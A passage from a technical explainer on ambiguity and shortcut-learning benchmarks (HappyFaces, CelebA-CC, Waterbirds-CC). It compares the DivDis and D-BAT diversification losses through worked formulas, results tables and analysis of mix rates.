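Daniels and colleagues vary the mix rate in both CC sets but keep the ratio between the two conflicting groups fixed, so blond men make up 2% of the conflicting images in CelebA-CC at every mix rate. At a mix rate of 10%, two faces in a thousand are blond men, and one appears in about one out of eight training batches of 64 unlabelled images. Two sets with the same mix rate can therefore differ greatly in how many training examples they contain of the rarer conflict.

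Some shortcuts don't divide naturally into two values. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses portraits like those of Bender and colleagues, with watermarks whose opacity ranges from 0 to 1, and splits the opacity at 0.5 to form four groups. Two smiling faces with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 look almost the same but fall into different groups, so accuracy by group is a less precise measure here than in HappyFaces.

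### What each score can hide

Three scores are common: average accuracy on the intended feature, worst-group accuracy on that feature, and accuracy on both features. The table shows these scores for five pairs of heads on a balanced HappyFaces test set, with expression as the intended feature. The first two scores are for the head in each pair that is better at classifying expression.

| What the two heads have learned | Average accuracy on expression | Worst-group accuracy on expression | Accuracy on both features |
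|---|---|---|---|
| Word; word | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| Expression; expression | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| "Happy" if both cues are present; "happy" if either is | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| Word; "happy" only if both cues are present | 75% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Word; expression | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The heads in the third row give opposite answers on every conflicting image, but neither has isolated a feature. In the fourth row, neither head ever labels a smiling person marked SAD "happy", even though the combined score is 87.5%. Aligned AI's requirement that both classifiers exceed 90% excludes this pair, but a classifier can still meet it with 64% on one group if it scores 100% on the other three, for an average of 91%.

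Average accuracy is least informative when the groups differ in size. At a mix rate of 50%, 86% of the target faces in CelebA-CC are not blond, so a classifier that answered "not blond" to every picture would be right 86% of the time. One that recognised everyone's hair colour except blond men's would be right 99% of the time. Both would have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Worst-group accuracy has the opposite weakness, since it may depend on very few images. A CelebA-CC test set of 1,000 faces at that mix rate would contain ten blond men, and each mistake on them would lower that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. Daniels and colleagues report a similar instability on the original Waterbirds, where one version of ACE had a spread of 12.8 points in worst-group accuracy but only 1.3 points in average accuracy. Confirming a small difference between methods in worst-group accuracy therefore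 requires several training runs.

The worst-group score also doesn't measure the second head. In the second row of the table, a method has found only the expression and still has a perfect score. That is enough if the makers want the expression, but the method would fail if they wanted the text. On the original Waterbirds, ACE and DivDis (Lee and colleagues' method) differed by less than two points in average accuracy on the birds but by almost 18 points on the backgrounds.

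Accuracy on both features detects this difference, but its floor depends on the test set's mix rate, as the formula above shows. Daniels and colleagues report the gain over standard training, which removes much of the floor's effect from the comparison. Someone who needs only one classifier may reasonably care more about worst-group accuracy, because a method can get worse at classifying backgrounds without getting worse at classifying birds.

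### Is it cheating to crop out the text?

Anyone who has seen the HappyFaces pictures could train one classifier on the part containing the text and another on the rest of the face. A reader who wanted to organise a competition asked how to prevent this in the discussion of the announcement. The benchmark's makers replied that they would ask participants not to do it, because it relies on the participants' implicit knowledge of what the features are.

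Another reader agreed that cropping would be cheating in a test of general methods, but pointed out that a customer would want a safety product to use everything its engineers knew. The makers accepted this and explained that they intended the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring a classifier in use, where features that used to agree unexpectedly stop agreeing. Engineers who knew the field would train the classifier, and the method would help them when that happened. The ban on cropping fits this purpose, because engineers can't crop out a shortcut they haven't anticipated.

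The competition went ahead in January 2023 as EffiSciences' *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), with a new dataset called human_age. It consists of CelebA faces with the word "old" or "young" written on them. The word matches the person's age in all 20,000 labelled images, while about 70,000 unlabelled images are divided equally among the four combinations of word and age. The rules forbade labelling by hand, other datasets, and pre-trained models other than those trained on ImageNet. Such rules are hard to enforce, and teams had to submit their code to receive a prize.

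A reader of EffiSciences' announcement asked about a participant who looks through the internal activations of a permitted ImageNet model, picks those likely to respond to faces and not to text, and trains a classifier on them. The written rules don't make clear whether this counts as labelling by hand. Even methods that follow the rules use some knowledge of the design. For example, Daniels and colleagues train exactly two heads on sets they know contain two features.

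The competition's scoring also differs from that of HappyFaces. Participants received a single accuracy on the unlabelled set and could submit several times to test different hypotheses, so they could tell from the leaderboard which feature was wanted. With equal groups, a classifier that uses only the text scores 50%, the same as guessing. A score of 64%, which DivDis reached after training on part of the data, could mean 64% in every group, or 100% on matching images and 28% on conflicting ones. HappyFaces came with two suggested challenges, at mix rates of 50% and 10%. The competition used only the first, so it did not test the case that counts most in HappyFaces scoring.

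### Could clustering solve the task?

The reader who raised the point about safety products also doubted that HappyFaces tests generalisation to new situations at all. To this reader, it looked more like a problem of sorting unlabelled pictures into groups, and they outlined a solution:

1. Sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters without using any labels.
2. Use the labelled pictures to find the cluster of smiling faces marked HAPPY (A) and the cluster of non-smiling faces marked SAD (B). Call the remaining two C and D.
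3. Build one classifier that answers "happy" for A and C, and another that answers "happy" for A and D.

If the clusters match the four combinations, one of these classifiers follows the expression and the other follows the word. The argument is sound, and it shows that the procedure relies heavily on the unlabelled pictures. However, the reader did not expect the procedure to perform best, because its first step ignores the information in the labels about two of the clusters, and suggested a clustering method that uses the labels from the start.

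The procedure is most likely to fail at its first step. Portraits differ in pose, lighting, hair and background as well as in expression, and nothing steers an algorithm that looks for four clusters toward the two features that matter to the benchmark. Low mix rates make this worse. At a mix rate of 10%, each conflicting group in a balanced set contains only 5% of the pictures, and blond men in CelebA-CC make up 0.2%. The reader also concluded that if general clustering does badly, two classifiers may not be enough to cover every way the features could separate.

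The makers did not answer this objection directly in the discussion. Daniels and colleagues, two of whom work at Aligned AI, later described ACE as a form of self-training, in which a model's own confident predictions serve as labels. They note that popular methods of this kind rely on the data forming clusters with few examples between them. Clustering is therefore closely related to one of the methods tested on the benchmark, which makes it less of a refutation.

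### Are pasted cues too easy?

A word written across a face is more conspicuous and uniform than most natural shortcuts, so success on HappyFaces may not carry over to ordinary photographs. One reader suggested filtering Waterbirds until the correlation was complete, which would be equally challenging and more natural. Waterbirds-CC is such a set, but it is only partly natural because its birds are cut-outs, as *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) notes. The edges of the cut-outs could affect how a network processes the picture.

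CelebA-CC avoids this problem because hair and gender appear in the same photograph, but it gives less control over the correlated features. Removing blond men and dark-haired women from the source data also leaves make-up, hair length and clothing correlated with the label, and a second head could learn any of them. In the joined images, the makers at least know that one half contains the digit and the other half the clothing or vehicle.

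*Spawrious* (2023) sets out six criteria for a better benchmark: photo-realism, more than two classes, classes that resemble one another but vary internally, detailed backgrounds, several training environments, and several levels of difficulty. More than two classes are needed because two make it too easy to be right by chance. Most of the sets above have two, so random guessing scores 50%, compared with 25% on the four dog breeds in *Spawrious*. Its realistic images come from a text-to-image model, which generates the breeds against six kinds of background.

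How hard a set is depends on more than the shortcut. EffiSciences also supplied a practice set, human_hair, which replaces age with hair colour because hair colour is much easier to classify. DivDis reached 97% on human_hair and 64% on human_age. The comparison is rough because the human_age figure came from training on only part of the data, but it suggests that a pasted word does not make a task easy when the other feature is subtle.

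## How can two heads be trained to rely on different features?

Two heads trained only on the HappyFaces labels can both learn to classify by the word. To prevent this, DivDis and D-BAT, two methods from 2022, add a second loss computed on unlabelled target pictures. DivDis trains the two classifiers to make statistically independent predictions on those pictures, while D-BAT trains them to make opposite predictions.

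### A head and its negation

Lee and colleagues, who designed DivDis, explain that they did not simply reward the heads for disagreeing because two heads can disagree while relying on the same feature. For example, if one head answers "happy" whenever the word is HAPPY and another answers "happy" whenever the word is SAD, they disagree on every picture even though both use only the word.

The cross-entropy loss penalizes the reversed head for getting every source label wrong, but a network that can tell source pictures from target pictures could avoid this penalty by reversing the word only in target pictures. If the target pictures were slightly darker, for example, a head could follow the word in bright pictures and reverse it in dark ones. That head would fit all the source labels and disagree with the word head on every target picture without using the mouth.

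If two heads always agree or always disagree, one head's answer determines the other's. But if one head uses the word and the other uses the expression, and the target pictures contain all four combinations of word and expression equally often, knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. DivDis trains the heads to reduce the mutual information between their answers, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

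### The DivDis loss

Each training step of DivDis uses a batch of labelled source pictures and a batch of unlabelled target pictures:

1. On the source batch, compute the cross-entropy loss of each head.
2. On the target batch, compute the mutual information between the heads' predictions.
3. On the same target batch, compare how often each head predicts each label with an expected share.
4. Add the three results, and change the weights of the backbone and all the heads in the direction that lowers the sum.

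The mutual information between two heads is

I = Σ p(a, b) × ln [ p(a, b) / (p₁(a) × p₂(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of labels. p(a, b) is the share of target pictures for which head 1 predicts a and head 2 predicts b, while p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head separately. If the heads' predictions are independent, p(a, b) equals p₁(a) × p₂(b) for every pair, so each logarithm is zero and I is zero. With natural logarithms, I is measured in nats.

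DivDis uses the heads' probabilities rather than counts of their answers, because a count does not change when a weight moves slightly, so gradient descent would not work with it. If head 1 gives "happy" a probability of 90% and head 2 gives it 20%, the picture contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to the entry for "happy, happy" and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the entry for "happy, not happy". The remaining 0.10 goes to the other two entries. Averaging these contributions over the batch gives p(a, b).

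The comparison in step 3 deals with another way to make the mutual information small. A head that gives the same answer to every target picture is independent of any other head, since its answer never varies. To discourage this, Lee and colleagues add a penalty for each head:

R = Σ p₁(a) × ln [ p₁(a) / p(a) ]

Here p(a) is the share of target pictures that the designers expect to have label a. The penalty is zero when the head's predictions match those shares. The complete loss is

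total = Σ cross-entropy + λ₁ × Σ I + λ₂ × Σ R

with one cross-entropy term and one penalty R for each head, and one I for each pair of heads. Lee and colleagues set λ₁ to 10 on Waterbirds-CC and tried both 0 and 10 for λ₂.

The expected shares must be guessed because the target pictures have no labels. Designers who expect the same balance of labels as in the source data can use the source shares. The guess need not be very accurate. On the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still close to 80% with an expected share of 0.1.

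### The loss on 100 unlabelled faces

For example, a set of 100 unlabelled faces might contain 25 of each combination of word and expression. The table gives the mutual information on this set for several pairs of heads, assuming each head is certain of every answer.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Both "happy" | Only head 1 "happy" | Only head 2 "happy" | Neither "happy" | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
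| Word | Word | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.693 |
| Word | Reversed word | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Word | Expression | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Word | "Happy" only if both cues are present | 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 0.216 |
| "Happy" only if both cues are present | "Happy" if either cue is present | 25 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0.085 |
| Word | Always "happy" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

For two word heads, the two entries that are not empty each have a share of 0.5, and each head answers "happy" half the time. The mutual information is therefore

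2 × 0.5 × ln [ 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5) ] = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

If one head's predictions are reversed, the pictures move to the other two entries and the result is still ln 2, so DivDis penalises a head and its negation as heavily as two identical heads. For a word head and an expression head, all four entries have a share of 0.25, so each logarithm is ln (0.25 / 0.25) = 0 and the total is zero.

Four rules based on word and expression fit the source labels perfectly. Of the possible pairs, only the word rule and the expression rule have a mutual information of zero. The pair in which one head requires both cues and the other requires either one is fairly close, at 0.085, although neither head has isolated a feature. The penalty R discourages this pair. The first head predicts "happy" for 25 faces and the second for 75, and because the expected share is one half, R adds 0.131 for each head.

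The head that always answers "happy" receives a penalty of 0.693. It would also get half the source labels wrong, so it is a danger mainly when the network can tell source pictures from target pictures.

A head that splits its predictions evenly on the conflicting faces is also penalised. If it follows the labels on the 50 matching faces and gives each answer a probability of 50% on the 50 conflicting ones, its mutual information with the word head is 0.131, so the loss still falls if its predictions move towards the expression.

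Lee and colleagues observed this process in the test set of points on a plane. For about the first 100 steps, the cross-entropy fell while the mutual information rose, because both heads were learning much the same boundary. Then the mutual information fell too, and the heads began to learn separate boundaries, one for each coordinate. In a harder version, one head still learned to use a coordinate that noise had made slightly unreliable even on the source data.

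### The worst-case argument behind D-BAT

D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training) starts from a question about a single model: how wrong could it be on the target data? Pagliardini and colleagues assume that some rule h* is right on both the source and the target data. Nobody knows which rule it is, but it must belong to the set H of rules that fit the source labels. Write D(h₁, h₂) for the share of target pictures on which two rules disagree. The first model's target error is then D(h₁, h*), and

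D(h₁, h*) ≤ max D(h₁, h₂), taken over all h₂ in H

One can find the right-hand side without target labels by searching for a rule that fits the source labels and otherwise disagrees with the first model as much as possible.

If the first model is the word rule, the expression rule disagrees with it on 50 of the 100 faces, and the two rules that combine the cues disagree with it on 25 each. The expression rule therefore produces the worst case of 50 errors.

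Keeping both models lowers the worst case from 50 errors to 25 for anyone who can later pick the better one. If the intended rule is the word or the expression, one of the models makes no errors. If it is one of the combined rules, each model makes 25.

### The agreement loss

To search for the second model with gradient descent, Pagliardini and colleagues replace the count of disagreements with a smooth loss. For two labels and one unlabelled picture, it is

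A = −ln [ p₁(happy) × p₂(not happy) + p₁(not happy) × p₂(happy) ]

The bracket contains the probability that the models would disagree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If the first model gives "happy" 99%, the loss depends on the second model as follows:

| Probability the second model gives "happy" | Probability of disagreement | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.0% | 3.92 |
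| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 98.0% | 0.02 |

The requirement that the second model fit the source labels becomes an ordinary cross-entropy term. The second model minimises

cross-entropy on the source data + α × average agreement loss on the unlabelled data

where α sets the strength of the disagreement. Training has two stages. The first model learns from the labels alone by standard training, and the researchers then fix its weights. The second model starts from random or pre-trained weights and minimises the combined loss.

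The same argument would allow training both models at once, and Pagliardini and colleagues tried it. In the main text they describe the training as unstable. In an appendix they report some successes but still advise against it, because the pair may no longer include the rule that standard training would have found. On points in a plane, training in sequence produced the simplest boundary and then a more complex one. Training both models together produced two boundaries that were fairly simple but more complex than those from training in sequence. The researchers prefer to keep a model that uses the simple feature, since nobody knows in advance whether it is the shortcut.

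With more than two labels, D-BAT compares the probability of one model's predicted label with the combined probability of all other labels. In the Colored MNIST source data, 1s are pink and 5s are orange, so the first model labels a pink 5 as "1". The second model can then lower its agreement loss by predicting any of the nine other digits, and this loss doesn't favour "5" among them. The second model has to learn the correct answer from the source labels, by learning digit shapes as another way to fit them.

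### What Theorem 3.1 proves

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a small idealised case. Their theorem uses colour and shape, but the proof is the same for word and expression:

1. In the source data, half the pictures are smiling faces marked HAPPY and half are non-smiling faces marked SAD.
2. The first model has learned the word and ignores the expression.
3. The unlabelled data contain only the other two combinations, in equal numbers.
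4. The first model answers "happy" for non-smiling faces marked HAPPY and "not happy" for smiling faces marked SAD. The average agreement loss is therefore half of −ln p₂(not happy) for the first combination plus half of −ln p₂(happy) for the second.
5. This average reaches its minimum of zero when the second model gives both of these answers with certainty.
6. The source labels fix its answers to the remaining two combinations, so it answers "happy" exactly when the face is smiling.

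Step 3 relies on the strong assumption that every unlabelled picture is a conflicting image. On such pictures, predicting the opposite of the word gives the same answer as following the expression. The theorem also assumes that the models can use only two features, which rules out strategies such as reversing the answer in dark pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues expect the method to work more widely, as long as the unlabelled data combine the features in varied ways, but the theorem does not prove this.

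The balanced set of 100 faces violates the assumption in step 3 because 50 of them are matching images. On these, fitting the source labels leads the second model to agree with the first, which the agreement loss penalises. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed this conflict for points in a plane in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. If both models are completely certain of every answer, a single agreement on an unlabelled point makes the loss infinite. Minimising the loss therefore makes the second model the exact negation of the first, so it gets the source labels wrong, whatever the value of α.

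Models that can be less than certain have a way out. Suppose that the first model is certain, that each step uses as many unlabelled pictures as labelled ones, and that the second model cannot tell the two sets apart. Let q be the probability that it gives to the correct label of a smiling face marked HAPPY. Such faces make up half the source data and a quarter of the unlabelled data, so q minimises

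−ln q − (α/2) × ln (1 − q)

The loss is lowest when the second model's probability for the correct label is q = 1 / (1 + α/2). This is 95% for α = 0.1 and 67% for α = 1, so in both cases the model still classifies the face correctly, but with less confidence. Once α exceeds 2, it gets the source pictures wrong. On the conflicting faces, nothing opposes the agreement loss, so the model can learn to follow the expression. D-BAT can therefore still work with a balanced set, but such a set limits how large α can be.

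Pagliardini and colleagues used values of α from 1 down to one millionth, depending on the experiment. They found that larger networks needed smaller values, and they think this is because a large network can more easily find another way to disagree on the unlabelled pictures, without using a different feature to classify the source data. They also preferred small values when the unlabelled data resembled the source data. If the first model is already right about most of the unlabelled pictures, strong pressure to disagree can force the second model into errors.

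### DivDis under complete correlation

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. The DivDis score is for the better of its two heads, which Lee and colleagues chose using 16 labelled target images. That choice alone can't explain the result, because choosing between the ensemble's two networks in the same way gave only 36.0%.

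Lee and colleagues also built four CelebA-CC sets from pairs of attributes other than hair colour and gender. The table compares worst-group accuracy on all five image sets. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Intended feature | Shortcut feature | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis without penalty R | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
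| Landbird or waterbird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 67.4% | 73.5% |

Group DRO was at a disadvantage here because it had no conflicting source examples to give more weight to. DivDis had the highest score in every row except the fourth, where it did worse than standard training. Standard training reached 71.9% in that row, which suggests that the network was already using wavy hair to some extent, and separating the heads then lowered the score. The penalty R raised the score by about five or six points in three rows and made almost no difference in the other two.

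DivDis also worked on pairs of sentences in which the presence of a negation word such as "never" always matched the label, raising worst-group accuracy from 22.8% to 71.5%. On images that joined a digit to a vehicle, it reached over 75% average accuracy on the vehicles, where standard training was at chance.

To test whether DivDis can separate more than two features, Lee and colleagues used Teney and colleagues' images, each of which has four informative parts. Ordinary networks had learned only one of these parts, the handwritten digit. Counting the best head for each part, DivDis with two heads reached 66.5% accuracy on house numbers, 62.5% on clothing and 51.5% on vehicles. With four heads, it reached 75.1%, 66.1% and 53.4%. The vehicle score is barely above chance, although a network trained on the vehicle alone can reach 68.7%. Separating the heads helped most with the parts that were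 easier to learn.

### D-BAT under complete correlation

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled pictures from the test distribution and, separately, with unlabelled pictures of other classes. The table gives average accuracy on the intended feature.

| Image set | Standard training | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures from the test distribution | D-BAT, unlabelled pictures of other classes |
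|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% (five digits only) |
| Digits with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digits with vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

These scores are for whichever of two models did better on validation pictures in which the shortcut was random. As with DivDis, choosing between the models therefore requires labelled pictures from outside the source data.

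About half the joined images in the middle column were matching ones, so D-BAT can find the second feature even without the theorem's assumption that every unlabelled picture is conflicting. The result for vehicles is weaker than the others, which may be partly due to the network. All three experiments used versions of LeNet, an early network with two convolutional layers, and small photographs of cars and trucks are harder for it to classify than digits or clothes.

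For the last column, Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from Colored MNIST's source and test data and used them, in random colours, as the unlabelled pictures. Standard training scored 27.1% on the remaining five-label task. The 90.1% is also for this task, so it is not directly comparable with the 90.2% for all ten digits. In the joined images, other kinds of clothing replaced the coats and dresses, and pictures such as frogs replaced the cars and trucks.

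The agreement loss partly explains why a picture of a frog can help a network learn to tell cars from trucks. Suppose the first model is 99% certain of its answer on a frog picture because of the digit. A second model that copied it would have a loss of 3.92 on that picture, while one that ignored the digit and was undecided about the frog would have a loss of 0.69. Ignoring the digit therefore greatly reduces the loss, and the second model must learn about vehicles to fit the source labels without it.

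However, the model could lower its loss further, to 0.02, by detecting when the lower half contains no vehicle and then reversing the answer based on the digit. It would then have learned to recognise frogs, but not to tell cars from trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when telling source pictures from unlabelled pictures is easier than learning a second feature. This may be why the score for vehicles fell from 73.3% to 58.0%, eight points above chance, while the score for clothing fell by less than six points.

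### The two methods on the same birds

The two groups used different image sets and scores, so their results don't show which method is better. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods on Waterbirds-CC with the same network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Over three runs, standard training averaged 30.1% worst-group accuracy, D-BAT 67.7% and DivDis 70.5%. The 2.8-point gap between D-BAT and DivDis is smaller than either method's standard deviation (3.2 points for D-BAT and 4.7 for DivDis).

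This independent test confirms that both methods work much better than standard training on this set, although DivDis scored about 12 points below the original 82.4%. Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the bird pictures and switched off the random changes that DivDis normally makes to training pictures, and either change could have lowered the score. The score for standard training changed even more, rising from 7.0% in the original experiments to 30.1%. DivDis therefore beat standard training by 75 points in the original experiments and by 40 in the independent test.

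### Shared or separate backbones

| | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One backbone with a small head for each classifier | A complete network for each classifier |
| Order of training | All heads together | One model after another |
| Ideal answers on unlabelled pictures | Independent | Opposite |
| Extra cost of another classifier | One more head | One more training run |

A DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of a standard one, because the network processes a target batch as well as a source batch. Further heads add little to this. In the experiment with four-part pictures, going from two heads to four increased the number of parameters from 3,428 to 3,496. D-BAT trains a whole second network as its second classifier, and the first network must also process every unlabelled batch.

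Both methods compare classifiers in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of classifiers. Five classifiers form 10 pairs, and 64 form 2,016. In DivDis, each comparison is a small calculation on predictions the heads have already made. In D-BAT, training the networks takes more computation than comparing them, and Benoit and colleagues considered 64 of them "prohibitively expensive".

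D-BAT also has difficulty with more than two models when there are only two labels, because if the first two models disagree about a picture, a third must agree with one of them. Requiring independence avoids this limit, since three heads that use three unrelated features can all be independent of one another.

A shared backbone saves computation, but simplicity bias may make it discard the harder feature. DivDis reduces this risk by using the mutual information loss to train the backbone as well as the heads. If the heads can become independent only by using the expression, gradient descent tends to preserve information about the mouth in the backbone. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet also helps, because it has already learned many features. If the backbone's weights are fixed, the heads can use only the features it already extracts.

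Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues tested D-BAT in this form on ImageNet (*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, 2024). They kept most of a large pre-trained network fixed and trained the last two layers of five classifiers in parallel. On slightly corrupted pictures, the five classifiers gave on average 1.04 different answers per picture, where 1 means that they always agree and 5 that they all differ. DivDis also averaged 1.04, and five ordinary classifiers averaged 1.09, so the disagreement losses produced no extra disagreement. Unlike the tasks above, ImageNet has no single shortcut that matches every label, so the result doesn't show that a fixed backbone would fail on HappyFaces.

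The backbone and the order of training can be chosen separately from the loss. Rubinstein and colleagues trained the classifiers together in their version of D-BAT, and Benoit and colleagues trained them in sequence in their version of DivDis.

### Stability of the two losses

Pagliardini and colleagues raise two objections to mutual information. The practical one is that small batches estimate it poorly, because it depends on shares across the whole target set. D-BAT's loss is an average over individual pictures, so even a small batch gives a fair estimate of it. With 16 pictures, two independent heads that split their answers evenly would still show about 0.03 nats of mutual information on average, by chance. That is small compared with the 0.693 nats of two identical heads, and DivDis performed well with estimates from single batches, so the objection seems minor at ordinary batch sizes.

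Pagliardini and colleagues also object that mutual information treats two classifiers that always disagree as if they were identical. Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a head and its negation use the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that when the unlabelled set contains only conflicting images, classifiers that use different features also disagree on every image. Which argument holds depends on the mix rate of the unlabelled data.

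D-BAT is meant to increase the number of unlabelled images on which two models disagree while both fit the source data. Gradient descent can't optimise this count directly, so D-BAT uses a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) studied two related losses, which other researchers had used to estimate a model's error on new data and to detect harmful changes in data. They proved that the best solution for these losses may not be the best for the count itself. The proof does not cover D-BAT's loss, but they note that it has no formal guarantee either. They also designed a substitute that has one, and it found more disagreement than the existing losses in nearly 80% of their tests. Those tests measured error bounds for existing models, so they don't show whether the new loss would give D-BAT a better second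 classifier.

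## How many conflicting images must the unlabelled data contain?

The DivDis loss is lowest when the two heads' predictions are independent on the unlabelled images, and the D-BAT loss is lowest when they are opposite. If both labels are equally common, a word head and an expression head give independent predictions when half of the images are conflicting, and opposite predictions only when all of them are. Each loss therefore suits a particular proportion of conflicting images (the mix rate), which real unlabelled data may not have.

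Suppose that only 10 of the 100 unlabelled faces are conflicting. The set then has 45 smiling faces marked HAPPY, 45 non-smiling faces marked SAD, and five of each conflicting kind. For a word head and an expression head that are certain of every answer, the mutual information is

2 × 0.45 × ln (0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats

The correct pair's mutual information was zero when 50 faces were conflicting. With only 10, it is higher, but still lower than that of any other pair built from the four rules that fit the source labels. For example, the pair in which one head requires both cues and the other requires either one now has 0.43 nats, and two word heads still have 0.69. But the correct pair no longer has the lowest possible loss, so DivDis pushes the heads away from it. Two independent heads that each answer "happy" half the time must disagree on 50 faces. Only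 10 are conflicting, so the other 40 disagreements must be on matching faces, where one head is wrong.

A head can partly satisfy this demand by becoming less confident. Suppose the word head is certain, while the other head follows the expression on conflicting faces and gives the correct label a probability q on all matching faces, labelled or not. With the weight of 10 that Lee and colleagues used for the mutual information, the loss is lowest at q ≈ 61%. With 50 conflicting faces, it is lowest at 100%. At 61%, the head still classifies the matching faces correctly, but it could lower the loss much further by using some unrelated difference between source and target pictures to disagree with the word head.

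D-BAT penalises the correct pair on 90 of the 100 faces. If both models are 99% certain, the average agreement loss is 3.5, while a model that reverses the word would have a loss of 0.02. Training on the source labels prevents this reversal only if the disagreement term is weak. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the second model gets the source pictures wrong once the term's weight α exceeds 1.1, compared with 2 for the balanced set.

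### A proof in two dimensions

Benoit and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that the two losses need different mix rates. They describe unlabelled data by its spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer. With two labels and one shortcut, the mix rate is one minus this ratio, so a spurious ratio of 0 means a mix rate of 100%.

Their examples are points in a square, and the source points lie in the upper-left and lower-right quarters. The intended rule is whether a point is to the right of the centre, and the shortcut is whether it is below the centre. Every classifier is a straight line through the centre, and the first one has learned the shortcut. To compare only the losses, Benoit and colleagues use DivDis-Seq, their sequential version of DivDis. Their Proposition 1 states what the second classifier will be:

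| Spurious ratio | Mix rate | Second classifier with D-BAT | Second classifier with DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | The intended rule | A diagonal line between the two rules |
| 0.5 | 50% | The shortcut, reversed | The intended rule |

The diagonal line follows from the demand for independence. The second classifier must agree with the shortcut on half of the unlabelled points. If it fits the source data, it agrees with the shortcut on all matching points, which are a share 1 − m of the total when m is the mix rate. It also agrees on the conflicting points that it gets wrong. If e is the share of conflicting points it gets wrong, then

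(1 − m) + m × e = ½, so e = 1 − 1/(2m)

At a mix rate of 50%, e is zero and the classifier is the intended rule. It gets a third of the conflicting points wrong at 75% and half of them wrong at 100%. Below 50%, the formula gives a negative number, because even the intended rule agrees with the shortcut on more than half of the points. The proposition doesn't cover these mix rates, even though they are the main focus of the HappyFaces benchmark.

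For D-BAT, even a small share of matching points makes the reversed shortcut the best solution if the classifiers are fully certain. But when Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, D-BAT's line turned gradually from the intended rule towards the reversed shortcut as the mix rate fell from 100% to 50%. A small neural network behaved similarly. At mix rates of 75% and 50%, D-BAT made the network misclassify source points, while DivDis-Seq did not. Ordinary DivDis, which trains both heads together, also found the intended rule at 50% but not at 100%.

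Pagliardini and colleagues had already run much the same test at a mix rate of 100%, as part of their case against mutual information. With one classifier fixed, the correct second rule had the greatest disagreement with it, but a diagonal rule had the lowest mutual information. The proposition implies that mutual information would do better than disagreement in the same test at 50%.

### Digits joined to vehicles

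Benoit and colleagues then varied the mix rate of the unlabelled images that join digits to vehicles, and measured the better classifier's accuracy on the vehicles in a balanced test set.

D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, as in the two-dimensional case. At other mix rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. Both methods got steadily worse as the mix rate dropped below 50%, and at 0% they did no better than chance because the unlabelled images contained no conflicts. The pattern was the same for images of digits joined to clothing.

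Pagliardini and colleagues' own result on these images seems at first to contradict the proposition. At a mix rate of about 50%, D-BAT scored 73.3% on the vehicles, but the proposition implies that it should learn the reversed shortcut and score only 50%.

However, the proposition assumes that the network is completely certain, and a less confident network can still learn the vehicles. The two groups also weighted the disagreement term differently. Pagliardini and colleagues never set the weight above 1, while Benoit and colleagues set it to 5 for D-BAT and 50 for DivDis to see what happens when disagreement is pushed as far as possible. Both groups used the same modified LeNet for these images, so the network is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

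The larger weight does not account for the whole effect of the mix rate. When Benoit and colleagues chose the best weight separately for each mix rate, D-BAT still did best at 100% and DivDis at 50%. They also found that larger weights generally gave better accuracy, which doesn't fit the simple calculation above, where a weight of 5 would make the second model fail on source pictures at a mix rate of 50%. That calculation assumes that the model can't distinguish source pictures from unlabelled ones, so the limit would not apply to a network that memorises its source pictures. Together, the experiments show that D-BAT can find the second feature at a mix rate of 50%, but works better when more of the unlabelled images are conflicting.

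The effect was much smaller on celebrity portraits. The table gives average accuracy on hair colour in CelebA-CC, with the spurious ratios converted to mix rates.

| Mix rate of the unlabelled portraits | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method again has its best score at the predicted mix rate, but switching between 100% and 50% changes the score by less than two points. D-BAT also has no advantage at 100%, where its loss should suit the data better. These are average accuracies, which can hide large changes in a small group such as blond men. The comparison is stronger evidence that some conflicting images are necessary than that each method has a narrow best range.

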